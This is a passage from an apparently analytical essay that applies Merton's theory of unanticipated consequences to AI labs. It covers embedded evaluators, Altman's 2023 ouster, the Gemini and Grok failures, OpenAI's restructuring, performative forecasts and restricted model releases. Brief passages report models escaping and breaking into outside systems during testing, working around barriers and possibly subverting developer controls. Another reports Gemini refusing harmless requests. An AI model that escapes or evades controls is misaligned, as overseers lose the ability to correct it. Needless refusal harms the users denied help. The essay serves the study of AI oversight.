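The law also has its own but-for test. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

The act's protection has gaps. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so a chatbot that flatters vulnerable users would probably not qualify. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher moved from a safety team to a product team might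 no longer qualify, so a reorganisation could leave fewer people protected.

### Outside assessors inside the labs

Outsiders who work in a lab's offices can see its internal evidence without depending on the lab for their careers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) said such assessors could watch models being developed, follow the decisions about them and talk to employees directly. The company acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what information the assessors should have, how they should report or who should pay them.

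A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, since some information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outsiders would instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that the company could not veto those conclusions. It can, however, require redactions. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

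OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor and lab | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
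| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months on whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks reviewing selected alignment tests and a handful of models | No results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
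| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

The first results show how much redactions can matter. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

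OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on reporting about internal-only models is a serious restriction because the models that attacked Hugging Face and escaped in September did so during testing or training.

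The rules on conversations make it harder to find out what staff foresaw. Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The vague unease about GPT-4o in April 2025 existed mostly in conversation and on Slack, so an assessor bound by these rules might have learned of it and been unable to report it. After the October firings, employees may also hesitate to mention such things to an assessor.

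Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has two features that other labs could copy. Transluce will publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved and declined, so readers can see what it could not examine. It will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and it can take disputes there directly. If the findings include a clear warning, the directors will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI. Accenture's independence at Anthropic is less obvious, since the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation.

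Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before Apollo's own pilot began, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on what developers do. Transluce's published terms give it no power to stop a training run or a release, so its findings will affect decisions only if the committee or the company's executives act on them.

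## Basic values and decisions taken on principle

Merton's fourth cause operates when people feel that a principle requires an action and so never examine what else the action will do. A shopkeeper who believes that nobody should work on a Sunday may close every week without ever estimating the lost sales, even though the estimate would be easy to make.

Max Weber, from whom Merton took his main example, called this outlook an ethic of conviction in his lecture "Politics as a Vocation". People who follow it do what they believe is right and leave the results to God, while people who follow an ethic of responsibility answer for the results they could foresee. Merton's "basic values" cause covers only people who do not consider the consequences. It excludes a shopkeeper who works out that closing on Sundays costs £10,000 a year and closes anyway, because the shopkeeper foresaw the loss and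 accepted it.

### How a value can defeat itself

Merton also described a paradox, that the "realization" of values may lead to their renunciation. He generalised it from Weber's Protestants, whose hard work made them wealthy and whose wealth then eroded their frugality. He suggested that believers may miss this because they care about having done their duty and not about what follows, or because they attend only to the part of life the value concerns. A religious duty, for example, can change the economy, which can then change religion.

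Most believers did not foresee this decline in religion, but John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, did. Weber quoted Wesley's fear that religion would always produce hard work and thrift, that these would produce riches, and that riches would weaken religion. Wesley tried to prevent this by urging Methodists to give away as much as they could.

The paradox applies only when people pursue the value with some success and that success weakens the value. If a company drops a principle because it lost to a competitor, or because its owners were outvoted, the paradox is not the cause.

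### Interest presented as principle

A company can describe almost any profitable decision as a matter of principle. One way to check is to see whether it kept to the principle when that meant giving up money. A firm's promise never to sell its users' data proves little if nobody has offered to buy the data, but it looks sincere if the firm has turned down $50 million.

Failing the test is weaker evidence about sincerity than passing it, because a firm that refuses $50 million and later accepts $5 billion may have meant its promise but been unwilling to turn down the larger sum. Passing suggests that the actor was sincere, but doesn't show whether it considered the consequences.

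Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard the test can be to apply. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), while Sam Altman testified that Musk had wanted profit and control. In 2017 the founders considered giving Musk a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary and the right to fill four of its 12 board seats, while Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would each have filled one. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that Musk told jurors he had intended his majority to shrink quickly.

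Musk gave $38 million to the charity and asked for any damages to go to its charitable work, which counts in his favour. But he also owned a rival, xAI, that would benefit from a weaker OpenAI whoever received the damages. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status in 2024. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and, as Fortune (2026) noted, did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

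### The removal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. The four directors behind the decision were Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered the board's ability to do its job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would take over while the board looked for a successor, and the board expected "a seamless transition".

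By Monday, more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The letter accused the directors of jeopardising the mission. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever signed it too and wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. Murati campaigned for Altman's return. Her replacement, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Altman was back five days after his dismissal.

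Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left OpenAI's board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. In March 2024 the company added three more directors with backgrounds in business and philanthropy, and Altman regained his seat. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

The former directors have been fairly consistent about their reasons for firing Altman. Toner claimed in 2024 that he had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In December 2023, Toner said the issue was trust, not AI safety, and denied that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

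The law firm WilmerHale reached the same conclusion after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people for a committee of the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'* reported at the time that staff had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough, which fits awkwardly with the firm's finding.

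Both can be true, because employees may argue about something that does not decide a board's vote. Concerns about trust and safety also overlapped. Sutskever's memo to the directors accused Altman of lying about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through an internal safety board. A director who cared only about honesty and one who cared only about safety could both have objected to that.

### What the directors expected

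Sutskever said under oath that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". WilmerHale found that the board thought removing Altman would ease internal management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale's client was the new board, which had some reason to make its predecessors look rash. Only the announcement of Altman's removal predates the revolt, and a board that expected chaos would not have said so there. Still, the three sources agree, and the directors had not prepared a response to a revolt, as they probably would have if they had expected one.

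Altman testified, however, that when the directors told him of their decision, he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late (Lopatto, 2026). If he is right, the directors were warned before they published, but only after they had made up their minds, and by the person they had decided not to believe.

The directors were better than most people involved at acting on principle when it could hurt them. The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI. According to Fortune (2023), a company lawyer told Toner that she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign at once, but she refused for several days. She argued that even the destruction of the company might be consistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled her saying something similar to OpenAI's executives, who had warned that the company would not survive without Altman.

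Toner's remark sounds like Weber's ethic of conviction, but she was discussing the consequence, so she had considered it by then. The revolt had already begun, however, and everyone could see the consequence. Her remark shows what she was prepared to accept at that point, but it is little evidence of whether she had thought of it a week earlier.

Error explains more of the outcome than basic values do. The directors had thought about what would follow, since they chose Murati as interim chief executive and expected her to keep the company steady. But they misjudged how she, the staff and the investors would react. Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but he called the final process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale also found that the directors gave important stakeholders no notice and Altman no chance to answer. Sutskever's memo had suggested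 people for the board to interview, but he knew of no director who had interviewed them.

The directors did have a reason for secrecy. Sutskever feared that if Altman learned of the discussions he would make them disappear, and the directors could hardly survey 700 employees without Altman finding out. Some of what they didn't know was therefore hard to learn. But *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* pointed out that the directors had talked for weeks without a leak, so they had time to work with lawyers, collect statements from the executives who had complained and write a fuller explanation, all without surveying the staff.

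Principle plays a smaller part under the but-for test. Directors of an ordinary company who believed that their chief executive was deceiving them might well have dismissed him too. But they would probably have consulted their largest investor first, because they would have had a duty to shareholders. McCauley had valued OpenAI's structure because it could resist pressure from investors. Directors who think investors shouldn't influence a decision may forget that investors can still react to it, which is the narrowing of attention that Merton described. Microsoft, which had put billions into OpenAI, offered the staff jobs within days. None of the directors has said that the mission kept them from thinking about Microsoft, so that link is an inference.

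The staff's appeal to the mission deserves the same scrutiny, because many signatories had money at stake. The crisis had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Others had different reasons. Campbell signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety.

### Gemini's images and Grok's posts

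In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received some images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for pictures of popes and America's founders produced similar mistakes. On 22 February, about three weeks after introducing the feature, Google stopped the chatbot from making pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice-president, explained the failure in a blog post the next day. Google's users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

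Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company xAI, failed in the opposite political direction. In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was repeating what he called legacy media, and asked users for facts that were politically incorrect but true. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. On 8 July the version that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

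In its apology, xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had restored outdated instructions. It removed lines one at a time to see which mattered and identified three as the main causes. The first told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, the second to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they had led Grok to echo extremist posts when it should have refused.

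Each company acted on a value and then disowned the result. The value explains the direction in which each product went wrong, but not why nobody noticed, since a tester could have found Gemini's mistake in a minute by asking for a picture of people from history. Google co-founder Sergey Brin attributed the failure mostly to a lack of thorough testing. Google's staff may have checked that pictures of doctors showed a range of people, as they intended, without testing requests where a range would be absurd. That would be neglect, one of Merton's forms of error, though commitment to a value can make it more likely.

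The evidence that values were the cause is weaker at xAI. The instruction to be engaging serves a social network's interests at least as well as it serves truth. The company also had a reason to describe the episode as an accident involving old code, because Musk had publicly asked for a less cautious chatbot. He presumably expected Grok to offend some people and accepted that. Only the extent of the offense, which went as far as praise for Hitler, was unanticipated.

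The two failures make it unlikely that either political leaning is itself to blame. Two cases are a poor sample, however, because every lab tunes its models towards some values and most of that tuning never makes the news.

### The argument for building frontier AI

Many people who fear advanced AI also build it. OpenAI's Charter (2018) held that the company must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). The argument is that powerful AI is coming anyway, that it matters who builds it, that safety research needs the most capable models, and that a leading lab can influence rivals and governments. If these claims are true and the benefits outweigh the harm of adding a competitor, safety-minded people should build frontier AI.

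People who argue that powerful AI is coming anyway partly control whether it does. Several of Anthropic's founders helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI in 2020, when few other organisations were willing to spend as much on a language model. Had they held back, others might have taken years longer to build a comparable model. Defenders reply that one group's restraint would only have postponed the same result. That reply is much stronger now, with companies in several countries training frontier models, than it was in 2015 or 2020. Even if the premise is true today, developers who acted on it earlier helped to make it true.

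Competing labs face the same pressures and may end up behaving alike, which critics cite against the claim that it matters who builds AI. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into outside systems during tests. But there is some evidence that Anthropic has acted on principle when it stood to lose by doing so. According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, months before ChatGPT showed how valuable being first could be. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between it and public models had narrowed, so the restraint was real but depended on what other labs were doing.

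Safety researchers can use smaller models, models with published weights, or access granted by a lab, which weakens the claim that they must build frontier models themselves. The reply is that some problems appear only in the most capable systems. OpenAI's long-running model, for instance, worked around barriers where earlier models had stopped. Outsiders could study such a system if the lab gave them access, and the embedded assessors of 2026 are an attempt at this. If this works, researchers will have less need to build a frontier model to study one.

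By the end of 2025, eleven other companies had followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, but its influence may not always favour stricter rules. In 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend a safety bill, SB 1047, so that its requirements could not be enforced before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that premature rules could lock in bad practices, and it later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A company may give honest advice about a rule it would have to obey, but it is hard to tell whether self-interest shaped that advice.

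Even someone who grants all four premises has to weigh them against the harm of a faster race. Suppose that the leading lab has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careless and 6 per cent if it is careful. A careful newcomer has a 30 per cent chance of taking the lead, but its entry adds 1 percentage point of risk whoever leads:

risk without the newcomer = 10 per cent

risk with the newcomer = 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 11 = 9.8 per cent

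Entry helps very slightly. If it adds 2 points instead of 1, the total becomes 10.8 per cent and entry does harm. The newcomer should enter only if doing so adds less than 1.2 points, which is its chance of leading multiplied by the 4 points that care is worth. These numbers are invented, and they leave out any good the newcomer does without leading. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the founders of a new lab have a strong incentive to choose estimates that favour entry.

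People who argue for staying at the frontier for the sake of safety have plainly thought about consequences, so the argument is not by itself a case of Merton's fourth cause, basic values. It could become one if a lab came to treat staying at the frontier as a duty rather than a conclusion. A lab that had last examined the argument's premises in 2021, and now treated any proposal to fall behind as a betrayal of safety, would be acting on a value in Merton's sense. Asking a lab's leaders what evidence would make them stop is a reasonable way to find out whether this has happened.

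### OpenAI's structure and Merton's paradox

OpenAI's corporate history is the best available test of whether pursuing a mission can erode it. The company was founded in 2015 to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase quoted by Fortune (2024) when the company was planning to become a for-profit. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract talent and raise large sums, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Sutskever explained why at the trial: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer" (quoted in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

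| Year | Form | Limit on investors' returns | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Non-profit | No investors | The non-profit's board |
| 2019 | "Capped-profit" company under the non-profit | 100 times the investment for the first investors, with any excess going to the non-profit | The non-profit's board |
| 2025 | Public benefit corporation | None | The OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, appoints the directors |

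OpenAI's 2019 cap on investors' returns resembles Wesley's remedy. The company would earn as much as it needed, but money above the cap would go to the charity. An investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the Foundation kept about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft held 27 per cent.

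OpenAI no longer has the freedom from financial need that it proclaimed in 2015. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, Tom's Hardware reported, and it has been preparing to sell shares to the public. Each step followed from an effort to serve the mission. Building the technology required computers, paying for them required investors, and the investors wanted returns. ChatGPT's popularity made each concession larger by increasing the need for computing power. So far this fits Merton's paradox closely.

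People disagree much more about whether OpenAI has renounced the mission itself. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, thought the non-profit had given up significant value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it received in return. When OpenAI's lawyer said the non-profit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford, Schizer replied that it could have had more.

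Both were talking about money, and a charity can be rich and still lose its purpose. How the company acts when its mission requires sacrifices is better evidence. It closed its Superalignment team after refusing the team much of the computing power it had promised, but in 2026 it halted its most advanced training twice. A company that had wholly abandoned its mission would have been less likely to pause training, although this one also had commercial and legal reasons to do so.

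The other doubt is whether the change was unanticipated. The founders debated a for-profit arm within two years, and in 2019 OpenAI publicly explained why it was taking investors' money. From then on, its leaders were knowingly accepting a compromise. They may not have foreseen how far it would go, but nobody has published a forecast from 2015 or 2019 to compare it with. Merton's explanation requires people who did not look ahead, so on this evidence his paradox describes what happened to OpenAI's independence from investors better than it explains why it happened.

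### Written conditions for stopping

People who commit to a course of action on principle can write down beforehand what would make them abandon it. Writing this down makes them imagine results they would rather not think about, and gives colleagues specific conditions to cite later. Before joining a lab, an employee can do this privately by listing the events that would make them resign.

In its Charter, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause has never visibly affected what OpenAI does. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close it is to success, so its leaders can always conclude that the condition has not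 been met.

OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, when its directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic had raised. Nothing in his testimony suggests that anyone invoked the Charter.

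A lab can also rewrite its conditions, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. A condition is not much use without a measurable trigger and a judge who does not lose money when the condition applies.

### Guardians of the mission

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a separate body the power to choose directors. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, own no shares in Anthropic and gradually gain the right to elect a majority of its board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

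The trust's early choices show little about its effect. The first two directors it chose were Jay Kreps, who co-founded a data company, and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix. Critics would have preferred safety experts, while Anthropic emphasised experience of building large companies. The trustees may have thought that directors with business experience would protect the mission well. But an outsider cannot tell whether the trustees chose freely or mostly approved people the company's leaders wanted, and their formal control would matter much less if they mostly approved the leaders' choices.

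The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the company it oversees. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and on safety matters the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. But when the structure took effect in October 2025, almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The Foundation also has a financial conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees do not, because its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. At the March 2026 valuation, 26 per cent of the company was worth about $220 billion, so a safety decision that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $22 billion.

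No public document shows either body stopping a release that its company wanted. This could be because executives take the bodies seriously enough that they have not needed to intervene, or because the bodies are powerless.

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale agreed that they had acted within it. But they could not make the staff stay or keep Microsoft from getting involved. A guardian that dismisses a chief executive therefore needs a credible successor and enough support among employees, and it has to explain its decision promptly. Anthropic's trustees could meet the same resistance if they elected directors who removed a popular chief executive.

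State officials have had the clearest documented effect. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. The following May, it announced that the non-profit would keep control, and attributed the decision partly to discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The officials had no stake in OpenAI, and its employees could not pressure them by threatening to leave for Microsoft.

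### A required review of consequences

A company can also require someone to examine a decision's likely results before anyone acts on it, even when the decision seems obviously right. OpenAI's directors could have done this in 2023 with a single page on what the staff, Microsoft and Murati would each do the following Monday. The reviewer should be someone who isn't required to share the value behind the decision, because people who share it may see questions about results as disloyal.

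When reviewing a product, people should look for cases where the value does not apply. Someone who tunes a model to show a range of people can write 50 requests that call for a range and 50 that do not, then check the model's output for both sets. The same method would have suited Grok, with posts that deserved a blunt answer in one set and posts by extremists in the other.

Such reviews have a discouraging record so far. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions, promised that employees could no longer make such changes without review, and announced round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later, an update with the faulty instructions ran for 16 hours. Perhaps nobody reviewed it, or a reviewer saw nothing wrong with the lines about bluntness and engagement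 because they described what the company wanted. Google took longer to make repairs. Raghavan promised extensive testing before Gemini made pictures of people again, and the feature returned about six months later, at first only for some paying users.

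## Predictions that change what they predict

Merton's fifth cause concerns forecasts about people. Unlike Halley's comet, people can hear a forecast and act on it, as workers did with Marx's. Forecasters usually assume other conditions will stay the same, but publishing a forecast can change them. A self-defeating prediction is a public forecast that fails because people act on it.

Some machines respond to forecasts too. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) discussed the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's example of a fire-control system, which aims a weapon. If the system predicts a miss, it corrects the aim, which makes its prediction false. Publishing a forecast of a comet's path can't make the forecast false in this way, because the comet doesn't respond to it.

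### Failed forecasts, warnings and self-fulfilling prophecies

Suppose a radio station forecasts a traffic jam on a bridge, but the bridge stays clear that day. The forecast was self-defeating if drivers stayed home because they heard it, and simply wrong if they had the day off and would have stayed home anyway. The but-for test for telling these cases apart is whether the bridge would have jammed without the broadcast.

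If the police requested the broadcast to keep drivers off the bridge, the forecast was a warning. The clear bridge was then an intended consequence, though a jam in a nearby tunnel might be an unanticipated one. The police might also have closed the bridge, which would have prevented a jam there even if no driver had believed the forecast. AI labs often warn about a model and restrict access to it on the same day, so if the predicted harm doesn't occur, it is hard to tell which of the two prevented it.

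In a self-fulfilling prophecy, by contrast, people make a false belief true by acting on it. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. He added that the prophet will then cite the collapse as proof of having been right from the start.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, uses the term more narrowly. At least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened, as the depositors do if they think the bank was already insolvent. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs does not count it. He also asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, since a bank that really was insolvent could have the same queue outside and also fail.

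### When a published forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, answered him in 1954 by showing that a forecaster can in principle allow for the forecast's effect. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof.

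A published forecast p and the outcome f(p) that follows its publication are both numbers from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if p = f(p). On a square graph with p along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the points where the two are equal form the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If f is continuous, the curve has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point comes true after it is published.

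Suppose p is the published probability that criminals will use a new AI model for a major cyberattack, and that a higher forecast makes defenders work harder:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

An expert correctly calculates that the chance is 90 per cent if nobody issues a forecast. Publishing that figure reduces the chance to 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.36. A forecast p that remains accurate after publication must satisfy p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives 1.6p = 0.9, or p = 0.5625.

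| Published forecast | Chance of an attack after publication |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

The accurate forecast leaves the world in more danger than the inaccurate forecast of 90 per cent does, so someone who wants to prevent the attack has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people stop believing the forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) starts from the principle that experts should not use predictions to manipulate the world this way.

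The main practical objection is that forecasters rarely know f. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters would also need to know how far people will believe them. If defenders react only half as strongly as the expert assumes, f(p) becomes 0.9 − 0.3p, and publishing a forecast of 0.5625 leads to an actual chance of about 0.73.

A forecaster who gets many attempts can sometimes find a forecast that comes true without knowing f. If the expert publishes 0.9 and then uses each outcome as the next forecast, the forecasts run 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.49, 0.606 and approach 0.5625. This works because each change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than the change itself. If it moved the outcome by more, the forecasts would swing further and further from the one that would come true.

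The proof also requires a continuous f, and real reactions can be abrupt. Suppose a government bans a model if the published forecast puts the risk of an attack at 50 per cent or more, and the ban cuts that risk from 90 per cent to 20. No forecast can then be correct, because the actual risk is 90 per cent after any forecast below 50 and 20 per cent after any other. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

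Perdomo (2025) showed in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can be right on average even when people react abruptly to forecasts, by choosing partly at random and learning from many trials. Facing that government repeatedly, a forecaster could publish a number just under 50 per cent three times in seven and exactly 50 per cent the rest of the time. Attacks would then follow half of the forecasts, matching the forecasts on average. But each forecast would be far from the true chance of an attack, which would be either 90 or 20 per cent. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass such tests of accuracy and still explain nothing about which outcomes occur.

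These results refute Morgenstern's claim that public forecasts about society must fail, but they give a lab little practical help. A lab announces a given model once and can only guess how its audience will react.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Either the warning and the delay had prevented misuse, or the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared.

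There is some evidence that the warning changed behaviour. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew by August of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, and some of them also chose a staged release. But these groups could build their own models, and their caution does not show that the warning deterred any spammers.

The August version is better evidence that the danger was small. People rated its text 6.72 out of 10 for credibility on average, compared with 6.91 for the full model. For more than two months, anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news had a tool nearly as convincing as the full model, and OpenAI noticed nobody using it that way. Other developers had also released larger models by November. Withholding the full model probably achieved little by then, although the earlier months are harder to judge.

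OpenAI could easily have missed some misuse, as it acknowledged. Its detector caught about 95 per cent of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and 100 of every 100,000 articles came from GPT-2, it would catch 95 of those and wrongly flag about 5,000 written by people.

The warning is also hard to judge because it described what people could do and gave no probability or date. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that people could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI was right that people could misuse the model but seems to have expected them to do so too early.

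Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made withholding the model pointless. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment". The two views are compatible, since an experiment can be informative without preventing any harm. OpenAI had also called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was unsure the decision was right, and expected others to be able to copy the model.

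Merton's fifth cause therefore explains little about GPT-2. The evidence suggests that the warning was more likely premature than self-defeating. If the delay did prevent some misuse, restricting access to the model probably mattered more than people's beliefs about it.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that such abilities would soon spread and could severely affect economies, public safety and national security. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model made large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

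Anthropic did not release the model to the general public. It gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic wanted to prevent the attacks it had forecast, so if no wave of attacks comes, that will be an intended result. Merton's cause will then apply only to side effects that Anthropic did not foresee.

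To credit the warning with preventing attacks, one would have to show that people repaired flaws because of it and that attackers would otherwise have used those flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. But Mozilla had access to Mythos and would presumably have fixed the flaws it found without a public warning.

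Organisations without Mythos are a better test of the warning itself. In a 22 May update, also called *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that the project had spurred many of them to check their code with models already on sale. Its business customers had used one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But Anthropic sells that service, and some customers might have bought it without the warning.

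Repairs to open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, were slow. By the May update, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14 per cent. Anthropic noted that many reports were recent and that some patches go unannounced. It also admitted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

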